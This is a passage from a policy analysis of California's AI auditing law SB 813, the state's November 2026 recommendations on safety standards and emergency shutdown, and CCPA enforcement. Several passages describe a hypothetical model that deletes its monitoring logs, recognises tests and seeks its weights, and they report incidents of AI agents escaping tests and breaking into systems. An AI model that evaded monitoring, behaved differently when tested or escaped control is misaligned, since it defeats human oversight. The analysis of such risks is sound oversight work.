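This commission would have had regulatory power, but only over auditors. It could designate IVOs, write regulations for them and charge them fees. It could also withdraw a designation if new technology made an IVO's methods obsolete, or if a system the IVO had verified caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to check for. The commission couldn't inspect, fine or stop an AI developer. Members would have received $100 for each day of work, plus expenses, so McNerney probably intended them to be part-time advisers.

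The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January.

### Seven members and two tiers of standards

In June, McNerney cut the commission to seven members and moved it to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which opened on 1 July. Newsom had chosen Rohit Chopra, a former director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to run the agency, so the commission would have worked under an experienced regulator.

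In the January version, each IVO would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, and the commission would have decided whether the IVO's plan was good enough. In the June version, the commission would write the standards itself, in two tiers. Auditors would use a "minimum compliance standard" to check whether an AI system met existing California law, and an "advanced safety standard" to identify systems that went substantially beyond it. The commission would also write the criteria for becoming an IVO, and the agency would designate auditors skilled enough to apply the advanced standards.

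In its 2025 form, a companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, set up an enrolment process for auditors in the Government Operations Agency and a central directory where companies could find them. Enrolled auditors could then carry out audits required by statute or regulation. Together, the two bills covered the work of a professional licensing board. AB 1405 would establish who could audit, while SB 813 would establish what auditors checked and how they could be suspended. SB 813 was to take effect only if AB 1405 became law.

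McNerney's commission would never form if legislators passed a third bill, AB 1709, and it created an "e-Safety Advisory Commission". That body would instead take over all the duties in SB 813, including responsibility for AI auditing standards, whether or not its members knew much about auditing.

### Would a standing body keep standards current?

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the June version on 1 July. Its analysis for that hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), quotes letters from several supporters and opponents and proposes amendments in reply.

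The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. A standing commission could keep revising its standards with help from independent experts. Changing SB 53's computing threshold takes a new bill, but the commission would not have needed one to tell auditors, for example, to disguise some of their tests so that models couldn't recognise them.

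However, the minimum standards could only measure compliance with existing laws. If California law didn't require developers to prevent some danger, the commission couldn't have added that duty. The advanced standards could have gone further, but they were voluntary. The Alliance's argument is therefore stronger for the tests than for developers' obligations, because the commission could have updated only the tests.

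The July amendments also weakened the commission's duty to revise its standards. The June text required it to review them at least once a year. The amended text required it to do so "regularly", because the committee feared that the commission would be in "a constant state of review" as its standards multiplied. That fear was reasonable for a small body, but a commission that took five years to revisit a standard could have claimed to comply. A fixed review schedule for the subjects that change fastest, such as tests of cyberattack ability, would have kept more of what the Alliance wanted.

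The standards would have mattered more if another law had required audits. The committee thought California had repeatedly failed to require audits mainly because it had no framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards. Illinois has required audits anyway, and its auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards, which are still at an early stage. A California commission could have written standards for those auditors to use. The strongest argument for the commission may have been that it would prepare California for compulsory audits later.

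### Can seven people master every field?

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, opposed the bill unless McNerney amended it. It pointed out that AI is used in healthcare, finance, transport, education and many other fields, each with its own technical problems. Established standards organisations bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees over many years. The Chamber argued that no seven people could have the knowledge to do this work.

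Taken literally, this argument would rule out most regulators. The head of the FDA doesn't understand every drug, and relies on staff who do. The number of commissioners matters less than whether they have good staff and can recognise good advice. But the June text gave the commission no staff of its own, and it required working groups only to gather "stakeholder input".

In response to the objection, the committee suggested that McNerney either give the commission more staff by tying it more closely to the agency, or have working groups draft individual standards and recommend them to the full commission. The second option resembles the specialised committees that the Chamber admired. The text as amended on 2 July adopted neither option and left the working groups unchanged.

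The Assembly Appropriations Committee later assumed that the agency would fill the gap with new staff and contracts with AI experts. It probably would have, but funding for the experts would have depended on each year's budget.

The Chamber could have made a better argument about who the seven people were. In July the seats went to:

- someone from a company with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI;
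- someone from a company with fewer than 100 workers that does the same;
- an academic who has researched AI safety;
- a representative of civil society;
- a representative of workers;
- an accountant with experience of checking AI and other technology systems;
- the Attorney General or a designee.

Only the academic had to know about AI safety. The larger company could have been a supermarket chain that used AI to order stock. McNerney had also dropped the January requirement that every member have qualifications in AI, along with the ban on members working for AI companies or owning their shares. So the June version gave the industry seats on the commission and removed the main protections against industry capture, and the July amendments didn't restore them.

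Company representatives might still have been useful. In 2025 TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that a purely academic approach could overlook what companies do internally to test and control risks. Giving a seat to an engineer from a frontier developer, and barring that engineer from voting on matters that affected their employer, would have addressed the complaint more directly.

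### Standards outside the normal rulemaking process

The Chamber's other objection was procedural. California agencies normally make rules under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which provides for public notice, comment and court review. SB 813 didn't make clear whether the commission's standards had to go through this process. The Chamber warned that the standards might end up working like regulations without the usual safeguards.

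The committee suggested that McNerney require standards to be adopted under the Act "to ensure transparency and fairness", but the July text still had no such requirement. The Appropriations Committee nevertheless budgeted for staff to take the standards through the Act's process, so two committees of the same house seem to have understood the bill differently.

The bill provided that nobody would be liable solely for failing to meet a standard, but a July amendment made an audit under a published standard relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI. A developer that had passed such an audit could show it to a jury as a sign of care, and a plaintiff's lawyer might ask why another developer had never had one. Insurers and large customers might also have started to ask for audits. Such pressures can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid, so the Chamber was right that the public should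 have a chance to comment on it first.

Normal rulemaking would have slowed the commission, however, and speed was supposed to be its main advantage. Developers might have moved on to a different kind of model by the time a revision cleared notice, comment and legal review. The bill could have let the commission issue temporary standards that expired unless it completed the full process. That would have allowed a quick response to a new danger while limiting how long an untested standard could last.

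### Who would choose the commissioners?

Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said it would support the bill if the Legislature appointed a "meaningful share" of the members, so that no branch of government had undue influence. In the June version, the Governor appointed five of the seven members. The other two were the president of the state Board of Accountancy and the Attorney General.

McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly choose the civil society member and the Senate Rules Committee choose the workers' representative. He also replaced the Board of Accountancy's president on the commission with an accountant chosen by the Governor. That left the Governor appointing four of the seven members, still a majority. The Appropriations Committee's analysis lists five Governor's appointees, but that would bring the total to eight members.

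Legislators would have chosen two of the seven members, which met the literal terms of Encode's request. But the Governor's four appointees could together have adopted a standard against the wishes of everyone else, including the Attorney General. To prevent that, the bill could have required five votes to adopt or repeal a standard. Members would have served four-year terms and could have been reappointed, so those who wanted to stay would also have had a reason to please whoever chose them.

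### Conflicting standards

TechNet opposed the bill outright. Ohio was considering its own system of IVOs and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme, and TechNet feared that companies working across state lines would face conflicting sets of "best practices". It also noted that California legislators were negotiating separate audit rules in two companion chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119. Under those bills, the Attorney General would write the professional standards for auditors. California could therefore have had a commission setting standards for AI audits in general and a general prosecutor setting them for chatbot audits.

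The July amendments partly addressed this. They would have required the commission to align its work with existing audit frameworks where practicable, and to accept audits companies had already completed under similar requirements. They included no procedure for resolving disagreements between the commission and the Attorney General. The Attorney General's seat on the commission would have helped the two coordinate, but it carried only one of seven votes.

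Industry groups had earlier made almost the opposite complaint. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and rules of professional conduct. SB 813 proposed a body to write both, and the Chamber and TechNet objected to that too. Their positions are consistent if international organisations write the standards instead, as TechNet had recommended in 2025, but a state that waits for those organisations can't control when they finish.

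### How the commission disappeared

The bill reached the Appropriations Committee on 5 August. The committee's analysis listed the commission's continuing cost as unknown, but "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars". The money would have come from the state's general fund, because the June rewrite had removed the power to charge IVOs fees. The estimate was much higher than the $7 million a year that the Attorney General's department expected to spend on AI expertise under SB 69. The commission would have covered AI in every industry, but the estimate was still high for a body that wrote voluntary standards.

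The California Department of Technology also raised "serious concerns", although the bill assigned it no duties. SB 53 already requires the department to recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, and the department expected the commission to produce competing recommendations and consult many of the same people. The overlap was real, although the department also had a bureaucratic interest in avoiding a rival. If the commission had published an advanced standard for frontier models while the department was proposing a different definition of a frontier model, developers wouldn't have known which to prepare for.

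The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 13 August by 11 votes to 3, with the commission still in it. On 24 August, McNerney amended the bill to remove the commission and both tiers of standards, and to give the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The clause that made the bill depend on AB 1405 was also removed during August.

Neither the final analyses nor McNerney's statement in them explains the change. The Senate's floor analysis of 30 August notes only that the Assembly's amendments "recast the responsibilities" of the agency and the IVOs. Cost is an obvious possible reason, though the committee responsible for costs had just let the commission through. Removing the commission also removed the grounds for the Department of Technology's complaint and the Chamber's argument about seven people. Any of these could have been the main reason, or McNerney may have wanted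 a bill that was sure to pass.

The Assembly passed the new version of the bill on 30 August by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate approved it the same day by 37 votes to none. Seven senators had voted against the January version. The Senate's list of the bill's opponents now contained only the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

### What the law does

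The chaptered text of SB 813, the official version filed after Newsom signed the bill, does not mention a commission. Many summaries still describe the law as creating one. As late as 15 September, the bill-tracking website GovBuddy had such a summary on its page, based on powers from the January version.

The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and how they can lose the designation. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has enough technical staff and manages its conflicts of interest. A later order speeds up this work. The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO.

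Much of the technical judgment has moved back to private bodies. Each applicant proposes its own tests and measurements, and the agency decides whether they are good enough. The agency needs expertise to do this, but the law reserves no seats for specialists and provides no dedicated staff or fees to pay for them. It does require the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report their findings to the Legislature. These groups can only advise, but if they are good, the agency may get more technical advice from them than it would have got from the seven commissioners.

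McNerney also changed the independence rules two days after removing the commission. The 24 August text defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The 26 August text dropped "financial" and expressly allowed an IVO to take payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described designated IVOs as "financially independent" in its analysis of the new text. As in Illinois, an auditor could meet the payment rule and still fear losing its client, although the agency can consider that relationship.

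The definitions may also cause trouble. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls needed to comply with state law. But it also says that an IVO can register without conducting compliance audits. This could leave it unclear whether an organisation such as METR, which tests what models can do, counts as an IVO. Presumably legislators meant it to, since Anthropic supported the bill on the grounds that IVOs would "technically assess advanced AI models themselves", while ordinary auditors check a company's controls.

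Anthropic's support for the bill fits its earlier opposition to the Frontier Model Division. The company also conceded that legislators would have to do more to make developers adopt safeguards and submit them to independent evaluation.

The Business Software Alliance thought the law gave undefined "identified standards" too much weight in lawsuits. The wording supports this complaint, because an audit is relevant evidence if it follows a standard "identified under this chapter", but the agency doesn't have to publish a list of those standards. Lawyers could argue about whether the agency had identified a particular standard or only considered it. The July version would have avoided this by requiring the commission to publish each standard with its date and the law it applied to.

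An attorney general will probably learn little from the new system. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model deleted entries from its monitoring logs, hires an IVO. The IVO disguises its tests and finds that the model still deletes entries. The IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods, its funding and changes to its application, but it doesn't have to include what it found. Under the January version, IVOs would have reported their combined results, the fixes they had ordered and whether developers had complied.

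The Attorney General could subpoena the IVO's findings during an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem. Legislators could connect IVOs with prosecutors, as in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could refer violations to the United States Attorney General.

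## California's November 2026 recommendations on standards and emergency shutdown

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom told state agencies to prepare stronger measures. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. Newsom was responding to several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of what he now wanted, such as a "kill switch", had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024.

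He asked the agency to consider at least four changes:

- requiring large frontier developers to have IVOs, the private auditors that SB 813 allows the state to designate, on their premises for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent checks of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works;
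- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the recent ones.

The list didn't include a new regulator. SB 813 gave the existing agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, but Newsom moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027. He also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the agency's first duties under AB 1405, the companion law that creates a registry of AI auditors.

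Governor Newsom named four outside advisers on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House Chief Digital Officer. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University studies AI alignment and new kinds of regulation. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study once led the White House science office. Rob Reich of Stanford University advised the federal AI Safety Institute.

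The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Newsom released it two days later in Washington, D.C., according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The report goes beyond his four questions by recommending that the state set minimum safety standards and have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposals would become binding only if the Legislature passed them and the governor signed them.

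### Standards, tests and licences

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework, so a company can comply by following a weak one. The agency instead wants the state to set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international standards. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess models continually and send state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Turkey's Anadolu Agency.

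Newsom's September order had instead suggested checking developers' documents against standards that an IVO considered adequate. If IVOs judged the standards as well as the companies, they could compete for clients by lowering the standards, as the Senate Judiciary Committee had feared in 2025. Under the agency's version, IVOs design the tests, but the state decides what a model has to pass.

The hypothetical model described earlier deleted entries from its monitoring logs, and its developer announced a fix after tests that the model could easily recognise. A state standard might require developers to confirm any fix in tests the model can't distinguish from ordinary work. An IVO would decide how to disguise the tests and how many to run. If the model still deleted entries in those tests, the regulator would see the result, which SB 813 doesn't guarantee.

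It isn't entirely clear which companies the standards would cover. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's press release announcing the report, promises "baseline standards for all AI developers", whereas UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower reading is more plausible, because a small company that makes low-risk software, such as a spelling checker, has little need for a catastrophic risk audit.

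The agency would also count a company as a large frontier developer if it spent enough on AI research, whatever its revenue. Under SB 53, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research but sold nothing would currently be exempt from most of the law's duties, because its revenue is below $500 million.

A cap on recursive self-improvement would be difficult for a prosecutor to enforce without new legislation, because using AI to design AI is legal and may have no victim. The agency recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give the state something to measure. Officials would still have to decide what level was dangerous, and a limit on computing power might miss a company that found a more efficient method.

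### Which office would do what

CalMatters' list of the recommendations doesn't include a new AI agency or commission. The proposed powers would go to "the state" or "state officials", and the accounts name an office for only a few of them.

| Task | Current California law | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Setting safety standards | Developers write their own frameworks | The state sets a minimum |
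| Testing models | Developers may hire an IVO | Licensed IVOs must test them |
| Approving auditors | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The state licenses IVOs and can revoke licences |
| Receiving auditors' findings | No office | State regulators |
| Receiving incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days | Government agencies, within 48 hours |
| Ordering an emergency shutdown | Only a court, usually at the Attorney General's request | State officials |
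| Investigating after a shutdown | No office | Office of Emergency Services |
| Suing for penalties | Attorney General | No change listed |

The Government Operations Agency seems the natural choice to set standards and license IVOs, because SB 813 already assigns it to designate them. If it also received their findings, it would have most of the functions of a dedicated regulator, but it would be closer to an expert division because it also has many duties unrelated to AI. It would need technical staff to write the standards and understand the findings.

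The Attorney General would presumably continue to sue over violations of SB 53 and general consumer law. Baseline standards would probably make these cases easier, because the state may now have to prove that a company departed from its own vaguely worded framework. If a law required every developer to keep its model weights on servers with specific protections, the state could check the company's conduct against that requirement.

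The agency would extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. In the log-deletion example, an outside tester who had run the disguised tests could then report to the Attorney General with less risk. IVOs' reports might be even more useful, but the accounts mention only "regulators" as recipients. Legislators would need to add the Attorney General or require the regulator to pass on evidence of a violation.

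### Auditors who need the laboratories' goodwill

The system depends on private auditors being willing to displease the companies they audit. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them. His statement is more believable because he had little to gain by making it.

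An auditor can give in to such pressure without falsifying results, for example by describing a failed test as an area for improvement or by not asking for another week of testing just before a launch. These choices are hard to punish because each could be an honest judgement. Revoking a licence would work better against an auditor that had plainly lost its independence or competence, which is when the agency recommends doing so.

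The agency also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. A developer could still pay for the evaluation, but it couldn't punish a critical auditor by hiring a different one the next year. This is a good solution to the problem of repeat business, and Illinois's audit law lacks it. It would work only if the developer also had to give the assigned auditor enough access to its models, as the agency recommends. Otherwise a developer could cooperate fully with auditors it liked and slowly with the rest.

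Assigning auditors is still only an option. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that the report leaves it to the Legislature to decide who selects auditors and who pays them. He called this encouraging, in a comment reprinted in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The question of who pays may be partly settled, though, because the agency also recommends funding CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors.

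Even if the state assigned auditors, it would have few to choose from. If only three IVOs could competently test frontier models, revoking one licence would leave two to cover every laboratory, so officials might hesitate to revoke it. Auditors' staff might also hope to work for a laboratory later. Evaluators based inside a company would see more than visitors, but they would spend every day beside the people whose work they were judging. The state could reduce this risk by moving them between companies, but they would lose some of what they had learned about each one.

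The state can delegate the tests, but it would also need some experts of its own who know which IVOs are good at testing for cyberattacks and which are good at detecting deception.

### How an emergency order would work

The developer would have the first chance to stop a dangerous model. The agency recommends that large developers prepare shutdown protocols, have them verified and demonstrate that they work. According to CalMatters, the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain the system.

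According to UA.News, officials would then need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. A single credible warning from an IVO might not meet that test. The wording may have changed in translation, and the Legislature could choose a different test.

Even a clear legal test might be hard to apply. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also notes that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent validation, and that models may behave differently in tests. If the log-deleting model's developer refused to disconnect it from the servers that store its weights, experts might disagree about whether there was a serious risk of losing control or just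 a bug in a model that had never reached the servers. A baseline standard could help by listing warning signs in advance, such as a model repeatedly trying to reach its weights and to hide those attempts.

The accounts don't name the office that would issue the order. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate because it already receives incident reports. But the recommendations would also require it to investigate after every order, so it would be reviewing its own decision. The Government Operations Agency could issue the order instead, on the advice of the people who read IVOs' findings. At the federal level, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). That department could order developers to slow or shut down models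 after a catastrophic incident, whereas California officials could act before one.

California's order would take effect immediately, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. For the log-deleting model, cutting off its access to the weight servers might be enough. If the model had already copied its weights elsewhere, officials might order the company to stop every copy under the company's control. A full shutdown would be the last resort for a model that hospitals and businesses were using.

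The developer could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to withdraw it once the imminent danger had passed. In the example, the developer might earn a withdrawal by retraining the model and letting an IVO run disguised tests. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. This would spread those lessons to other developers, which a court case against one company might not do.

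A shutdown order is only useful if officials know which model to stop. During the Hugging Face intrusion they wouldn't have known, because OpenAI hadn't yet identified its own models as the attackers. The escape on 20 September ended within a few hours, probably too soon for officials to gather evidence and write an order. Automatic shutdown by the developer would have helped more in both cases, if its monitoring had worked. State orders are better suited to dangers that last for days, especially if the developer doesn't want to stop.

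Emergency shutdown orders also work poorly for open models, whose weights anyone can download. An order could make the developer stop offering the model, but it couldn't stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

### An order compared with a restraining order

Currently, if a developer refused to stop a dangerous model, the Attorney General could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, an injunction that lasts until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

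| | Proposed emergency order | Temporary restraining order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must persuade whom | The developer must persuade a judge to suspend it | The Attorney General must persuade a judge to grant it |
| What the state needs | Strong evidence of an imminent danger | A legal claim likely to succeed, and evidence of serious harm if the court waits |
| The model during the argument | Stopped or restricted | Running |
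| If the state is wrong | Developer and customers lose until a judge or official lifts the order | Same, but a judge may reject the request before anyone loses anything |

The difference in speed between a dedicated regulator and prosecutors may be smaller than it looks. California courts can hear an urgent request within a day or so, sometimes without notice to the other side. Preparing the request is likely to take longer, because the Attorney General's lawyers would have to find an expert, establish what the model had done and have it explained to a judge under oath. An official who had been reading IVO reports on the model for months could skip much of this. Most of the regulator's advantage would therefore come from already knowing the model, and prosecutors could gain some of that advantage if they received the same reports.

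The Attorney General must also identify a law that the developer has broken or is about to break. If a model is dangerous but its developer has done nothing illegal, public nuisance may be the only available claim. The emergency order would depend only on the danger.

Which procedure is better depends partly on how much harm a delay could cause. Suppose a restraining order takes three days to obtain, and a dangerous model has a 6% chance of causing $50 billion in harm during that time, for an expected harm of $3 billion. If the developer earns $20 billion a year, all from this model, a three-day shutdown would cost it about $165 million in revenue. On these invented figures, officials should act at once if they think there is more than a 5.5% chance that the model is dangerous.

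But customers would lose money too. If the total loss were $1.5 billion, officials would need to be more than 50% sure. A demanding evidence test therefore makes more sense for a widely used model than for an internal one, which a developer can stop without disrupting anyone else. The Legislature could write a separate test for each.

In an article about a June 2026 federal order that affected Anthropic, the defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks also warns that sudden government action can cut off millions of paying users and push them toward cheaper Chinese models. The article recommends that Congress define the authority, an agency decide cases and courts review the results, rather than leaving the decision to the companies. California's proposal takes much the same approach. Predictable rules about when the state may act would reduce the damage, but they wouldn't help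 a business whose software stopped working overnight.

Neither procedure necessarily compensates a developer if the order against it turns out to be mistaken. Private plaintiffs who obtain an injunction in California usually have to post a bond to cover the other side's losses, but the state doesn't have to. A developer's main protection is therefore quick court review.

The Constitution may require such review. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of how governments might restrain dangerous AI, argues that restricting access to a model would be an administrative prior restraint, meaning that officials would block speech before it occurs. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the United States Supreme Court held that officials who block speech must promptly go to court and prove their case. If judges applied that rule here, California couldn't wait for the developer to sue. An order to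 stop a model from breaking into computers would be easier to defend than an order to withdraw a chatbot, because hacking isn't protected speech.

Legislators could prepare for this by making each order expire after, say, three days unless the state asked a court to extend it. The order would stop the danger immediately, and the state would still have to prove its case. The Attorney General's lawyers would probably present that case, so using the emergency power would require prosecutors as well as specialists.

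Reich complained that the cafeteria at an AI laboratory gets more oversight than its models, according to Newsroom America. Kitchens are also a useful comparison for emergency orders. A California food inspector can immediately close a kitchen that poses an imminent health hazard, and the owner gets a hearing afterwards. People accept this partly because the inspector can see the hazard, such as sewage on the floor, and the closure affects only one kitchen. Officials ordering an AI shutdown would often have weaker evidence, and their orders could affect far more people.

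### Reactions and the next Legislature

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report moved the conversation forward on issues such as independent evaluation. CalMatters quotes nothing from him on shutdown orders or mandatory standards. Cuéllar also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 published eight days before Newsom's announcement. Just over two years before the recommendations, Anthropic had said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years.

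The reactions Newsom's office collected were naturally favourable. One came from Bullock, who had expected the kill switch proposal to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by the report's advice on how shutdown powers should work. He cautioned that the value of incident reporting would depend heavily on a bill's wording. He also joked that the report was banning recursive self-improvement, though the press release describes only a power to cap it.

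AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, praised the combination of government standards and independent checks. It wanted the IVOs' first priority to be monitoring progress toward recursive self-improvement. It also urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers, because AI developers wouldn't wait for the legislative calendar. Newsom had in September raised the possibility of a special session.

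The report can be criticized for covering only catastrophic risk and leaving out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors replied that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. That is plausible for some harms, such as a chatbot's advice to a suicidal teenager, which an auditor can test with simulated conversations. It is less plausible for job losses, which depend on how employers use a model.

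Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Becerra has experience of both kinds of enforcement, first as California's Attorney General and later as head of the federal health department, which includes the FDA. Wiener won't be in Sacramento to write the bill because voters elected him to Congress in November. He has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

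The recommendations were still proposals at the start of December 2026, because state legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, but legislators could make it effective immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Even then, the state would need time to license IVOs, and the Government Operations Agency has until May to publish its criteria for them.

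## California's privacy law, enforced by an agency and the Attorney General

California's proposed AI commissions never opened, so they have no record to compare with the Attorney General's. The closest comparison available is under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which a specialist agency and the Attorney General both enforce. The law lets Californians find out what personal information a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop the business from selling it.

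At first the Attorney General was the only public enforcer. When legislators passed the CCPA in 2018, they told him to write the detailed regulations as well as sue violators, according to a court opinion published by California Courts. Then-Attorney General Xavier Becerra's regulations took effect in August 2020. That November, voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the CCPA, created the California Privacy Protection Agency and gave it the job of writing the rules. The Attorney General kept the power to sue. The agency now calls itself CalPrivacy, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

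### How the agency works

Under Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, a five-member board runs the agency. The Governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. No one appoints a majority of the board, whereas the Governor would have appointed a majority of SB 813's AI commission. But whoever appointed a member can remove them at any time, so a governor who disliked the agency's direction could replace two of the five.

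Proposition 24 also guaranteed the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, after a smaller sum for its first year. The Frontier Model Division would have had no such guarantee. $10 million would pay for about 40 people at the cost per position that the Attorney General's department expected under SB 69.

CalPrivacy can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a sworn complaint, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). It can also drop a complaint or give the business time to fix the problem, taking into account whether the business meant to break the law and whether it had already started fixing the problem. To go further, the agency must send the business a summary of the evidence and then decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe a violation occurred. If there is, another section reproduced by Counsel Stack requires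 the agency to hold a formal hearing under the state's Administrative Procedure Act.

The agency's Enforcement Division brings cases and its Board decides them, according to CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*. The Board can order a business to stop a practice and fine it up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves a child under 16, adjusted for inflation. The Attorney General can seek the same amounts in court. A business can ask a judge to review the Board's decision, but the judge will normally defer unless the Board abused its discretion.

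This procedure should be faster than a lawsuit, but companies have seldom tested it because most of them settle, and the Board approves an agreed order. The Attorney General's privacy cases also end in settlements, which a judge must approve. The record therefore mostly shows how well each enforcer negotiates.

The agency still needs the courts if a company refuses to hand over information. Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and home stores, argued that CalPrivacy couldn't investigate conduct from before 2023. In August 2025 the agency asked a court in Sacramento to enforce its subpoena, according to Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Levies Record $1.35 Million Fine* (2025). The company settled the next month and accepted the authority the agency had claimed.

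The CCPA prevents the two enforcers from pursuing the same case. CalPrivacy must pause an investigation if the Attorney General asks to take it over, and can resume only if the Attorney General decides not to proceed. Once the agency has issued a decision, however, the Attorney General can't bring a CCPA suit over the same violation, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.199.90*. This protects businesses from paying twice, but a lenient agency settlement could also block a stronger lawsuit, so the Attorney General has to know what the agency is working on and step in before it finishes.

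### Nineteen cases

The two tables list CCPA cases that each enforcer had concluded by late November 2026. They leave out cases that CalPrivacy brought only under the Delete Act, a separate law that requires data brokers (companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with) to register with the agency. Where an investigation began as part of a wider industry review, the time in the last column runs from the start of that review. A dash means the starting date is unclear.

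**Attorney General**

| Date | Company | Main allegation | Penalty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Sephora | Sold data without saying so and ignored opt-out signals | $1.2 million | About 14 months |
| Feb 2024 | DoorDash | Traded customers' data without notice | $375,000 | — |
| Jun 2024 | Tilting Point Media | Collected and shared children's data from a mobile game | $500,000 | — |
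| Jul 2025 | Healthline | Failed to honour opt-outs | $1.55 million | — |
| Oct 2025 | Sling TV | Made opting out difficult | $530,000 | About 21 months |
| Nov 2025 | Jam City | Offered no proper opt-out in its mobile games | $1.4 million | — |
| Feb 2026 | Disney | Applied opt-outs to only some services and devices | $2.75 million | About 2 years |
| May 2026 | General Motors | Sold drivers' location and driving data | $12.75 million | About 2 years |
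| Oct 2026 | Lyft | Offered no opt-out inside its app | $1.8 million | 19 months |

**CalPrivacy**

| Date | Company | Main allegation | Penalty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | Honda | Demanded too much information from people opting out | $632,500 | About 19 months |
| May 2025 | Todd Snyder | Had a broken opt-out tool | $345,178 | — |
| Sep 2025 | Tractor Supply | Ignored opt-out signals and had an outdated privacy policy | $1.35 million | About 20 months |
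| Feb 2026 | PlayOn Sports | Made people accept tracking to use their tickets | $1.1 million | 14 to 26 months |
| Feb 2026 | Ford | Added a verification step to opt-outs | $375,703 | — |
| Aug 2026 | LocateSmarter | Registered late and demanded partial Social Security numbers | $116,490 | About 6 months after the missed deadline |
| Nov 2026 | FedEx | Denied selling or sharing data while using advertising trackers | $2.975 million | — |
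| Nov 2026 | Hertz | Ignored opt-out signals | $1.55 million | — |
| Nov 2026 | Filson | Offered three ways to opt out, none of which worked | $217,987 | — |
| Nov 2026 | Polaris | Had a "Decline All" button that didn't stop sharing | $910,986 | At least a year |

An opt-out signal is a browser setting that automatically tells every website not to sell or share the visitor's data. Most of the cases in both tables concern these signals or other ways of opting out.

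### Pace

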